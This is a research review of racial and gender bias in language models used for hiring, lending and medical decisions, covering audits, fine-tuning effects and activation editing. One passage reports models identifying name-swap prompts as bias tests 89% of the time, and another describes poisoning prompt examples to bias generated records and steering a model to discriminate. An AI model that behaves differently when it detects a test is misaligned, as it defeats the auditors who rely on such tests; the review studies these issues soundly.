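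Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it.

Part of the increase may come from stricter selection rather than a stronger association. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt and 40% with the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are near the cut-off, where a small change in score would alter the decision. A lender that tests a model on strong applications could miss a disparity for the same reason.

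The models also responded to a single line about a college. Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured the graduates of the historically Black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

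The models' written reasoning did not reveal these effects. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, it recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because of her long experience and leadership, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because the format was outdated. An employer who checks only the explanations would find both decisions plausible.

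### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the signal inside the model by editing its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. The researchers averaged the activations for texts with Black-associated names and for texts with white-associated names. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. They then changed each activation v to

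new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

where v · u is the activation's position along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the groups average 5 and 1, so b is 3. An applicant at 4.6 moves to 3, and so does everyone else, which means that later layers can no longer use that direction to tell applicants apart. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every token and layer, and did the same for gender.

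The edit cut the gaps in four open-weight models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked on the college résumés, although the researchers had found the race direction using names. This is the best evidence that the models inferred race from the colleges, since a direction that tracked only names would have had little effect on those résumés.

After the edit, Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while Mistral and Gemma 2 lost less than half a point. Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Raising the less favoured group's rate to match the other's would increase the average by only half the gap between them, so the edit must have made this model more lenient in general. A bank that used the method would need to reset its cut-off.

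### What the hiring results can't settle

Tan and colleagues studied hiring, as did Karvonen and Marks, so their results may not apply to loans, diagnoses or sentences. A résumé contains far more cultural detail than a typical row of a loan file, and a lender would have no obvious reason to include a page about company culture in a prompt. Neither study has records of how the candidates later performed, so neither can measure an equal opportunity gap. The finding most likely to carry over is that a fairness instruction that works in one prompt may fail in another, but researchers would still have to test it on credit or medical records.

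In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared hiring with lending and medical triage. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked applications in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points against Black names to 0.2 in their favour.

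The lending and triage rankings were less precise and did not rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic profiles in each area. When all four applications were identical except for the names, the models always declared a tie. When asked about the purpose of such a request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on groups of applications that also differed in quality, which the models rarely recognized as tests.

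### Why a low average can hide a larger effect

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) also found small effects of names in *When Names Change Verdicts*, using ICE-GUARD, a test of ten kinds of decision. They tested 11 models on 3,000 short cases they had written, changing either a demographic signal (usually a name), the prestige of a source or credential, or the framing of the same fact. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in five of the ten areas and the average for all ten.

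| | Demographic signal | Credentials | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Healthcare | 0.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Hiring | 2.7 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Criminal justice | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Investment advice | 4.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of all ten | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that credentials and framing matter much more than demographics. Much of that difference comes from investment advice. Without it, the averages are 1.9% for demographics, 3.9% for credentials and 3.3% for framing. Some credential swaps also changed relevant evidence. In one, the recommendation to buy a stock came from either JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog, and an investor could reasonably trust the analyst more.

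The demographic average of 2.2% is also lower than the rate for trivial edits. Changing only punctuation or replacing a word with a synonym altered about 5% of decisions. The demographic average is therefore not evidence of bias by itself, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

An average can conceal a large effect in one area. If names changed 22% of decisions in one of ten areas and none in the others, the average would still be 2.2%. The figures for each area rule out an effect that extreme for the models as a group, but each model saw only ten cases per area for each type of change. Even with all 11 models combined, the lending result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-5.2 cases based on real COMPAS records, demographic swaps changed 7.5% of its decisions (confidence interval 4.6% to 12.0%), compared with 2.0% in their invented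 cases.

A low rate of changed decisions can also hide a consistent preference for one group, because ICE-GUARD counts the changes regardless of whom they favour. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recorded which candidate was favoured in 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in having a Black- or white-associated name. Gemma 4 31B gave the two candidates different answers in 547 pairs (2.3%), favouring the Black-named candidate in about 354 and the white-named candidate in about 193. Random differences would have favoured each group about equally. The resulting gap in interview rates is only 0.67 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be noise, and an employer that screens a million applicants would apply it to all of them.

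### Leaving the decision to a fixed rule

Basu and Chakraborty also tested a way to keep irrelevant details out of the decision. The language model only fills in a short form, and a fixed program decides. For a loan, the form records whether credit is good, fair or poor, whether employment is stable, and whether debt is low, medium or high relative to income. The program gives two points for good credit and one each for stable employment and low debt, then approves anyone with at least two points.

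The rule never uses the name, but the form can still be biased. Suppose two applicants with different names both have fair credit, low debt and the same patchy work history. If the model calls the first applicant's employment "stable" and the second's "unstable", the second scores one instead of two and is refused.

For demographic, credential and framing swaps combined, the method reduced the share of changed decisions in seven of nine models. The share fell from 5.5% to zero in Kimi K2.5 and from 5.3% to 0.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. In GPT-5.2, it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently. In university admissions, framing changed none of the models' direct decisions but changed 16.3% of those made with the form. The approach seems safest when the form records facts, such as the number of missed payments, and riskier when it requires a judgement.

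### Stated groups, implied groups and reversed results

Developers train models to respond carefully to explicit mentions of race and sex, so a model might show bias only when a name implies a person's group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which models passed explicit tests of bias but showed bias in indirect tests. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, looked for this pattern in medical decisions. They described the same patients to four open-weight models, either stating race and sex or implying them with a name. No difference between groups remained significant after correction in either version, but this part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

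*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) subtracted how often a model decided against members of a group from how often it favoured them. In most models, this net figure was lower when names implied the group than when explicit labels stated it. A lower figure can mean less favouritism or more decisions against the group.

The choice of cue can change which group appears to benefit. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and measured how each cue changed a model's answers relative to no cue. The changes for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 when the type differed. The changes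 therefore depended more on the type of cue than on the user's race. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues produced more favourable answers for Black users and others for white users. The study covered users asking for advice, not applicants, but the result of a lending audit that relies on names alone could also depend on the choice of cue.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) notes that names are often an unreliable signal of a person's group, and instead uses details such as "Person A prays namaz" to imply that someone is Muslim. Models also have preferences about names that may never affect a real decision. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small models which of two names best completed a sentence. The models tended to choose women's names, but the order of the names had the largest effect. White-associated names had an advantage in three of the five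 models in the main analysis and a slight disadvantage in the other two. The models had no qualifications or other evidence to consider, so the study tested associations rather than decisions.

The direction of the bias also differs between models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 recommended candidates with white names for interviews 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of the 13 favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the original bias. That is plausible, but the study tested only one older model.

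The same model can favour different groups in different tests. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o ranked female candidates higher and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked male candidates higher. Karvonen and Marks also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their test with the top-10% limit, and every gender gap they found favoured women.

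## When fine-tuning or prompting makes the bias larger

Fine-tuning usually moves a model towards the patterns in its labelled data, but the model's disparity between groups can still end up larger than it was before fine-tuning, or larger than the disparity in the data. Researchers call either result bias amplification, so they can disagree about whether the same model amplifies bias if they use different baselines.

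### Three baselines

Suppose a lender fine-tunes a language model on its past loans, and the resulting model has a demographic parity gap of 0.15 between men and women.

| Baseline | Gap | The fine-tuned model's gap of 0.15 is |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the training data | 0.10 | 0.05 larger |
| The same model before fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 0.25 | 0.10 smaller |
| A classical model trained on the same loans | 0.11 | 0.04 larger |

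The fine-tuned model is more biased than the labels and the classical model, but less biased than the pretrained model. Switching from boosted trees to the fine-tuned model widens a lender's gap by 0.04, while fine-tuning narrows the gap by 0.10 if the lender already makes decisions by zero-shot prompting.

Comparing the model's gap with the gap in the labels shows whether the model exaggerates the disparity in past outcomes. Matching the labels doesn't make the model fair, because the labels may reflect past discrimination. The comparison works only with the demographic parity gap. The equal opportunity gap is calculated from errors against the labels, so it is always zero for the labels themselves, and any model with a gap would count as amplifying bias.

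### The baselines on real data

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the second and third baselines on the same datasets. Their credit data covers 30,000 credit card customers and is unrelated to the German Credit dataset. The table gives parity gaps, with the classical figures averaged over four conventional methods.

| | Classical | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | GPT-4o-mini, 16 random examples | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
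|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.168 |
| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.224 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 | 0.608 | 0.393 | 0.432 |
| Credit cards, sex | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Credit cards, age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.057 |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap on five of the six tasks. On COMPAS, the fine-tuned model's gap for race was well below its zero-shot gap but still 1.5 times the classical one, much like the invented case. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, however, had a gap of 0.229 on the same task, below the classical average, although it was less accurate than GPT-4o-mini (64.5% against 67.5%).

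In the credit card data, fine-tuning tripled GPT-4o-mini's gap between age groups, but only to about the level of the classical models. Whether fine-tuning appears to increase bias can also depend on the measure. On COMPAS, it slightly reduced the parity gap between men and women but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.149 to 0.199.

For the fine-tuning results, Li and colleagues used a single split of each dataset and tested it three times, so small differences such as 0.057 against 0.053 mean little. The large zero-shot gaps are better supported. On Adult, GPT-5 and three other newer models had zero-shot gaps between men and women of 0.250 to 0.445, all above the classical 0.181.

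Fine-tuning designed to reduce bias can increase it. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used LoRA to bring models' answers closer to those of the people they were imitating, focusing on the five personas each model imitated worst. The average mismatch for these personas fell by 16.8% in Bielik-11B but rose by 13.9% in Qwen3-4B, though the rise was not statistically significant after correction. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), when models directly compared speakers of different dialects, fine-tuning reduced the disparity in ratings of determination and aggression but increased it for intelligence and politeness.

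### How a model exaggerates the gap in its labels

A model can amplify the disparity in its labels without any bias from pretraining. Suppose 60% of the men and 45% of the women in a loan file repay, and sex is the only information the model has about them. Its best estimate of the probability of repayment is 0.60 for every man and 0.45 for every woman. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender approves all the men and none of the women, so a gap of 0.15 in the labels becomes a gap of 1 in approval rates. A model with perfect information about each applicant would approve exactly those who repay, and the gap in approval rates would be 0.15.

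Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, studied this kind of amplification with image classifiers. They created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some pictures, and made inversion more common in one class than in the other. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. With two groups and two classes, their measure of amplification is equivalent to:

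amplification = ½ × (gap in predictions − gap in labels)

For the invented lender, this gives ½ × (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.025. A negative value means that the model has dampened the bias.

When inversion was equally common in both classes, there was no bias to amplify. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the labels, until the labels were so biased that there was little room for more. The classifiers amplified the bias most early in training, when they had learned to recognise inversion but not yet the objects in the pictures. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two tasks, so that the classifier had to predict inversion and the objects defined the groups, the classifier dampened the bias early in training instead.

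To test this explanation, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group. The classifiers dampened the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture was clearly more visible than the class picture. Loan records probably resemble the second case, since a single word gives the applicant's sex, while the model has to infer from many weak cues whether the applicant will repay.

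Beyond a certain point, adding training pictures reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little amplification, probably because the classifiers had too few examples to learn the bias. A pretrained language model may behave differently with few examples, because it may already have learned the association during pretraining. The smallest and largest classifiers amplified the bias more than those in between.

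These results come from repeated, controlled experiments, so they are strong evidence about how amplification can arise, but weaker evidence about lending, where the groups are real and differ in many ways besides one visible mark.

### Imbalanced groups in a housing audit

When one group is much larger than another, fine-tuning gives the model more chances to correct its mistakes about the larger group. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) examined data on 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people, with about four men for every woman. Outreach workers saw each client at least once a month from 2019 to 2021. The task was to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing.

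The researchers tested a random forest and Llama models with 17 and 70 billion parameters. For each housing level, they calculated how far each group's true-positive rate was from the rate for all clients. The table gives the mean and the largest of these differences across race and gender groups.

| | Accuracy | Mean difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.071 | 0.174 |
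| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 0.232 | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, zero-shot, with casenotes | 0.308 | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with casenotes | 0.686 | 0.021 | 0.097 |

Fine-tuning tripled the larger Llama model's accuracy but also made the mean difference six times as large. The fine-tuned model was still more accurate than the random forest and, on average, no less fair. The model's true-positive rates were usually lower for women than for men, especially after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortage of women in the data.

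That explanation is plausible, and the forest's equally large mean difference also suggests that the data was the source. But when the researchers added artificial records of women until there were about 70% as many women as men, fairness and accuracy did not consistently improve. Liu and colleagues also found that repeating women's records in the Adult dataset didn't help.

The casenotes are short, heavily redacted notes that outreach workers wrote after each meeting. A language model summarised them, and the researchers added the summaries to the prompts. This cut the mean difference from 0.071 to 0.021 with the fine-tuned model but raised it from 0.012 to 0.039 with the zero-shot model, so extra information about each client did not always make the predictions fairer.

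Another change to the prompt had equally erratic effects. The researchers told the models which feature the random forest relied on most, the best housing a client had reached before 2019. This reduced the mean difference to 0.042 in the model fine-tuned without casenotes. In the model fine-tuned with casenotes, accuracy stayed at 0.686, but the largest difference rose from 0.097 to 0.470. Past housing may carry earlier discrimination into the predictions, but that doesn't explain why the hint had opposite effects on the two models.

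Chance could explain much of this. The researchers set aside 15% of the clients for testing, about 70 people, of whom perhaps 14 were women. That leaves only a few women at each of the four housing levels, so one changed prediction can move a true-positive rate by 20 points or more. The audit is valuable because it uses records from a real service, but it can't establish how much the imbalance contributed.

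### Models too inaccurate to show a gap

The zero-shot Llama 70B model had the smallest mean difference in the housing audit, but its accuracy of 0.232 was below the 0.25 expected from picking one of the four levels at random. Its small gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness, as is GPT-3.5's near-zero gap on German Credit. When fine-tuning teaches such a model to use the real predictors, the gap can grow, and a researcher who compares only the two versions will report that fine-tuning amplified the bias.

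The rise in the credit card data has a similar explanation. Zero-shot GPT-4o-mini had an average recall of 0.555 across the two outcomes, compared with 0.5 for giving everyone the same answer. Fine-tuning raised recall to 0.647 and brought the age gap up to the classical level. But low accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap, because the same zero-shot model had a parity gap of 0.087 for sex, four times the classical gap.

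*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) reports an extreme case in small models without instruction tuning. With no examples in the prompt, two Gemma models with one and two billion parameters had exactly 50% accuracy on Adult and no racial gap, the same result as giving one answer every time. With four examples, one for each combination of race and income, their accuracy rose to 66% and 65%, and parity gaps of 0.08 and 0.07 appeared.

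In both the prompt and the test set, high incomes were equally common among Black and white people, so the models' predictions had a larger racial disparity than either set of labels. The disparity could come from an association learned in pretraining or from differences in other columns, and the experiment can't separate the two. With eight examples, the larger model's gap fell back to 0.01 as its accuracy dropped to 58%.

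### Weak evidence about the individual

Sivakumar and colleagues found much more bias in ambiguous sentences than in ones where the grammar gave the answer. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on decisions about school students. They wrote 900 short case descriptions and varied only the words for the student, such as "low-income student" or, as a control, "a student". Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash 3.5, used a four-point scale to answer questions such as how likely the student was to succeed.

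The average difference from the control was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete information such as grades and attendance. The difference fell most for labels of social class, from 0.31 with only the label to 0.08 with average grades. In questions about plans after graduation, a student described only as low-income scored 0.59 points below the control, and one described only as affluent scored 0.39 above it.

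The differences were small even with average grades, which leave room for answers to move in both directions. Average grades are the better test because strong or weak grades could shrink the differences artificially by pushing every answer to one end of the scale. The result is fairly good evidence that models rely more on group labels when they know little else about a person.

The effect did not always disadvantage the groups that usually face discrimination. When a description was vague but negative, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the control. The cases were invented, so nobody can compare the answers with how real students did. The obvious concern in lending is an applicant with a short credit history, whose record contains little evidence apart from group signals.

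### Too few examples, or skewed ones

A handful of labelled examples can mislead a model by chance. Suppose a prompt describes 16 past borrowers, three of whom defaulted, and that men and women are equally common among defaulters in general. The chance that all three defaulters are the same sex is still one in four.

A few examples in the prompt can narrow or widen the gap. Sixteen random examples narrowed GPT-4o-mini's zero-shot gap on five of the six tasks that Li and colleagues studied, but widened the age gap in the credit card data from 0.018 to 0.100. *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approval, describes cases in which eight examples introduced large equal opportunity gaps. Examples seem to help most when the model starts with a large gap, and are more likely to add one when it starts with almost none.

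Examples chosen to favour a disadvantaged group can also widen the gap they were meant to narrow. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the model 16 examples, all from the disadvantaged group and all with favourable outcomes. On COMPAS, this raised the racial gap from 0.393 with random examples to 0.553. On Adult, it slightly reduced the gap between men and women, from 0.145 to 0.128.

### From the prompt to a synthetic table

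Organisations with little data sometimes ask a language model to write extra records, then train an ordinary classifier on them. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, tested whether skewed examples in the prompt can bias the classifier's decisions this way. They first varied how often women in the examples had high incomes, while keeping the rate for men at one half. The rate among women in the synthetic records rose roughly in proportion to the rate in the prompt, and the rate among men barely moved. The synthetic records followed the prompt more closely with 80 examples than with 20, so adding examples makes the problem worse if they are skewed.

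The researchers then imitated an attacker who replaces some of the 80 examples with invented ones. For COMPAS, the invented examples described Black defendants who reoffended despite fairly moderate criminal histories. Each model wrote 5,000 records, and they trained a random forest on these records and tested it on real defendants. The table shows the racial parity gap.

| Model writing the records | Synthetic records, no attack | Synthetic records, 60% invented examples | Classifier, no attack | Classifier, 60% invented examples |
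|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 70B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.57 |

A random forest trained on real records had a gap of 0.13. One trained on records generated by Qwen had a gap of 0.34 even without an attack, which suggests that the language model can itself add disparity. The attack hardly changed the classifiers' F1 scores, so an organisation that checked only predictive performance would probably miss the attack.

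The attack affects classifiers less reliably than it affects the records. On Adult, it raised the gap in Qwen's records from 0.11 to 0.36, but the classifier's gap only rose from 0.09 to 0.11. Recasens and colleagues report a second COMPAS comparison with Granite and a random forest, in which the attack reduced the classifier's gap from 0.52 to 0.41. The table above shows an increase from 0.12 to 0.29 in what appears to be the same setup, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

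Generated records can widen a gap even without skewed prompts. In *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on real rows from Adult to write new ones. A neural network trained on the new rows was as accurate as one trained on the real rows (84% for both), but its equalized odds gap between men and women was larger, at 19.8 percentage points instead of 11.2. Its demographic parity gap was slightly smaller, at 17.3 points instead of 19.8.

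### Conditions and evidence

| Condition | Direction of effect | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes differ between groups in the labels, and the group is easier to recognise than the outcome | Larger gap than in the labels | Strong for image classifiers, indirect for loans |
| One group is much larger in the fine-tuning data | Larger gap than zero-shot, but similar on average to a random forest | Weak: one audit with about 70 test clients, and adding records of women did not reliably help |
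| The model is too inaccurate to use the real predictors | Often a small gap at first, which grows as accuracy improves | Moderate: the pattern appears in three studies, with exceptions |
| The input contains little evidence about the individual | Larger differences than with detailed evidence, though not always against disadvantaged groups | Fairly strong for school advice, untested there against real outcomes |
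| The prompt contains only a few labelled examples | Smaller gap than zero-shot on most tasks, larger on some | Moderate: six tasks with one main model, plus smaller experiments |
| The examples used to generate a table are skewed | Larger gap in the generated records, usually but not always in classifiers trained on them | Strong for the records, mixed for the classifiers |

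## Credit decisions: unequal approvals, and equal approvals with biased internals

Language models usually predict repayment less well than boosted trees, so *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) calls it unusual to use one as a stand-alone credit model. Researchers more often propose using a language model to extract signals from text, such as a description of the applicant's business, and passing them to a conventional model. The paper cites such proposals but no survey of lenders, so it is unclear how many banks work this way in 2026.

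### How bias could pass through an extracted score

Suppose a language model reads each applicant's description of their work history and gives it a stability score from 0 to 10. Boosted trees then predict default from the score and the rest of the file, without seeing the applicant's sex. If the language model scores women one point lower than men with the same history, a woman with a score of 5 is as safe a borrower as a man with a score of 6. The table gives invented default rates, assuming equal numbers of men and women at each score.

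| Stability score | Men who default | Women who default | Trees' estimate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 9% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 9% | 6% | 7.5% |

A man and a woman with the same history both have a 9% risk of default. The trees estimate 7.5% for him and 10.5% for her, so a lender that refuses anyone above 10% approves him and refuses her. More repayment records would not correct this, because the trees can only learn the average default rate for men and women together at each score. They could learn to adjust the score if they had the applicant's sex, but fair-lending law generally forbids lenders to use it. The lender can still find the problem by running a matched-pair test on the language model's scores.

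The main experiments on credit don't test this route. In all of them, the language model makes the lending decision itself.

### Loan files from Ghana, Germany and the United States

*Accept or Deny?* compared ten open-weight models on 614 loan records from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany (the German Credit dataset) and 1,451 from the United States. The record counts for Ghana and the United States may be swapped, because the paper's summary gives 13 columns for Ghana and 18 for the United States, while its column descriptions list 17 for Ghana and 13 for the United States.

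The researchers wrote each record in seven formats. In JSON, a common data format, an applicant might appear as "{age: 24, sex: female, housing: rent}". In GReaT, the same record becomes "age is 24, sex is female, housing is rent", and in LIFT it becomes an ordinary sentence about a 24-year-old woman who rents her home. The other four were a list, a series of short sentences, an HTML table and a LaTeX table. The models included base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and two versions of FinMA, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on financial text. The researchers averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt.

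Given records in JSON and no examples, none of the models matched a simple logistic regression, and most did no better than giving every applicant the same answer. The GReaT format helped on the Ghanaian records, and the list and short sentences helped on the German ones, but writing the record in more natural language gave no consistent advantage. On the American records, the researchers also estimated how much each column contributed to the answer, and most decisions seemed to depend on the loan's identification number. They call this analysis inconclusive, but it does not suggest that the models understood credit risk.

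Adding two to eight solved examples, balanced between men and women, raised the F1 score by 4.9% to 59.6%. Most of the gain came from the first two examples. The gender gap did not consistently improve, and the effect varied by country and format. With eight examples, some formats had equal opportunity gaps above 0.10 on the Ghanaian records.

The table gives equal opportunity gaps for some of the models, tested with JSON and no examples. A positive gap means women were at a disadvantage.

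| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression | −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| FinMA-7B-full | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The row for random guessing casts doubt on all the others. Random guesses don't depend on gender, so any gap they produce is due to chance, yet two of these gaps are more than twice as large as any gap from a language model. The German test set has 200 applicants, and in a sample of that size, gaps due to chance should usually be below about 0.2. Either the groups in the comparison were very small or something went wrong in the calculation. Either way, a gap of 0.16 or 0.17 is weak evidence of bias.

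The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on financial data may amplify historical gender bias. They base this largely on FinMA's gap on German Credit, which does not record sex reliably. They also didn't test the model FinMA was built on, so they can't separate its effect from that of the financial training.

The Ghanaian records give sex as 0 or 1 in the default format, so without examples the models could not reliably tell which applicants were women. The outcome column also records whether the bank granted the loan, although the prompts asked whether the applicant would repay. An equal opportunity gap on this data therefore compares how often the model agrees with the bank's past approvals of men and of women. If the bank held women to a higher standard, a model that reproduced its decisions would show no gap. The bank may well have done so, since the data come from earlier research on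 gender discrimination by Ghanaian banks.

The comparison between formats is somewhat more reliable than the individual gaps, because the same applicants appear in every format. According to the abstract, GReaT and LIFT tended to raise accuracy but widen gender gaps. The results are too noisy to justify choosing a format on that basis. It is safer for a lender to test a model in the exact format the lender will use, since a result from one format may not hold in another.

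### Equal approvals in 1,500 matched applications

Tripathy and Buckmann avoided the problem of comparing different people by writing 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Each application gave a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, the loan's size relative to the property's value, and a county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name, which was common among Black Americans in one and among white Americans in the other. They used 15 names for each group.

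The main model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B. The researchers allowed only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny, and took the one with the higher logit, the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. The margin, the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", shows how close each decision was.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave different decisions in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. The margins were about the same at every level of credit score. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of white names. The test therefore rules out a large disparity, but it could miss one as small as the 0.67 points that Gao and colleagues found in hiring.

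Approvals rose with the credit score, so the result doesn't come from the model ignoring the application. The version of Gemma without instruction tuning did ignore it and approved everyone. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, both instruction-tuned, also treated the two groups equally.

### The difference inside the model

The researchers then looked for traces of race in Gemma's activations. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the two versions of each application:

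μ = average over all pairs of (h for the Black name − h for the white name)

Here h is the activation, and μ is a list with the same number of entries. The magnitude of μ grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. If the name had no consistent effect on the activations, the differences would largely cancel out and μ would be close to zero.

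Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying information about race while learning not to use it, with a final safeguard that suppresses it just before the answer. But in their measurements, the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it starts to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaks. Much of the growth may therefore reflect activations getting larger from layer to layer, with the difference making up a similar share of them throughout.

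The drop in the last layer may have a similar cause. Gemma rescales its activations after the final layer. If the last measurement came after that step, the rescaling would have shrunk the difference along with everything else. The activations for the two groups also pointed in slightly less similar directions in the last layer than before, which is evidence against a safeguard that removes the difference.

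### Steering the decision

The presence of information about race doesn't show that the model can use it in a lending decision. To test this, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it is running and leaves its weights alone. Karvonen and Marks had removed a race direction from the activations of hiring models. Tripathy and Buckmann added one:

new h = h + d × α × μ

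The sign d is +1 to push an application towards the Black average and −1 to push it towards the white average. The strength α ranged from 0 to 40. The test covered 100 of the pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 applications with white names and 31 with Black names.

Pushing the 32 approved white-name applications towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials at a strength of 40. The other three combinations changed far fewer decisions:

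- approved applications with Black names, pushed towards the white average
- denied applications with white names, pushed towards the Black average
- denied applications with Black names, pushed towards the white average

A simple racial penalty would not produce this pattern, because pushing denied applications with Black names towards the white average should then have turned some into approvals. Those denials may have been too far from the cut-off to reverse, since Gemma denied most applications and many had poor credit scores. But that can't explain why approved applications with Black names mostly stayed approved when the researchers pushed them the other way. Pushing the activations hard does not cause denials in every direction, so the direction seems to matter.

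The direction was different in Qwen2.5-14B, where steering had the most effect on applications with Black names and worked in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the sensitive layers disrupted the model so much that "A" and "B" together received less than half the probability, so its decisions there mean little. An asymmetry found in one model therefore doesn't show which group another model might disadvantage.

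Tripathy and Buckmann also found that someone who deliberately sets out to make an apparently fair model discriminate can succeed.

### Does strong steering show a bias that matters in normal use?

Replacing a white name with a Black one moves the activation by μ on average, which is a strength of 1. In the matched pairs, which already tested a change of that size, 22 of 1,500 decisions changed and neither group gained. A strength of 40 adds a vector forty times as large, roughly 40% of the size of the activation itself, and no name in the experiment had an effect close to that.

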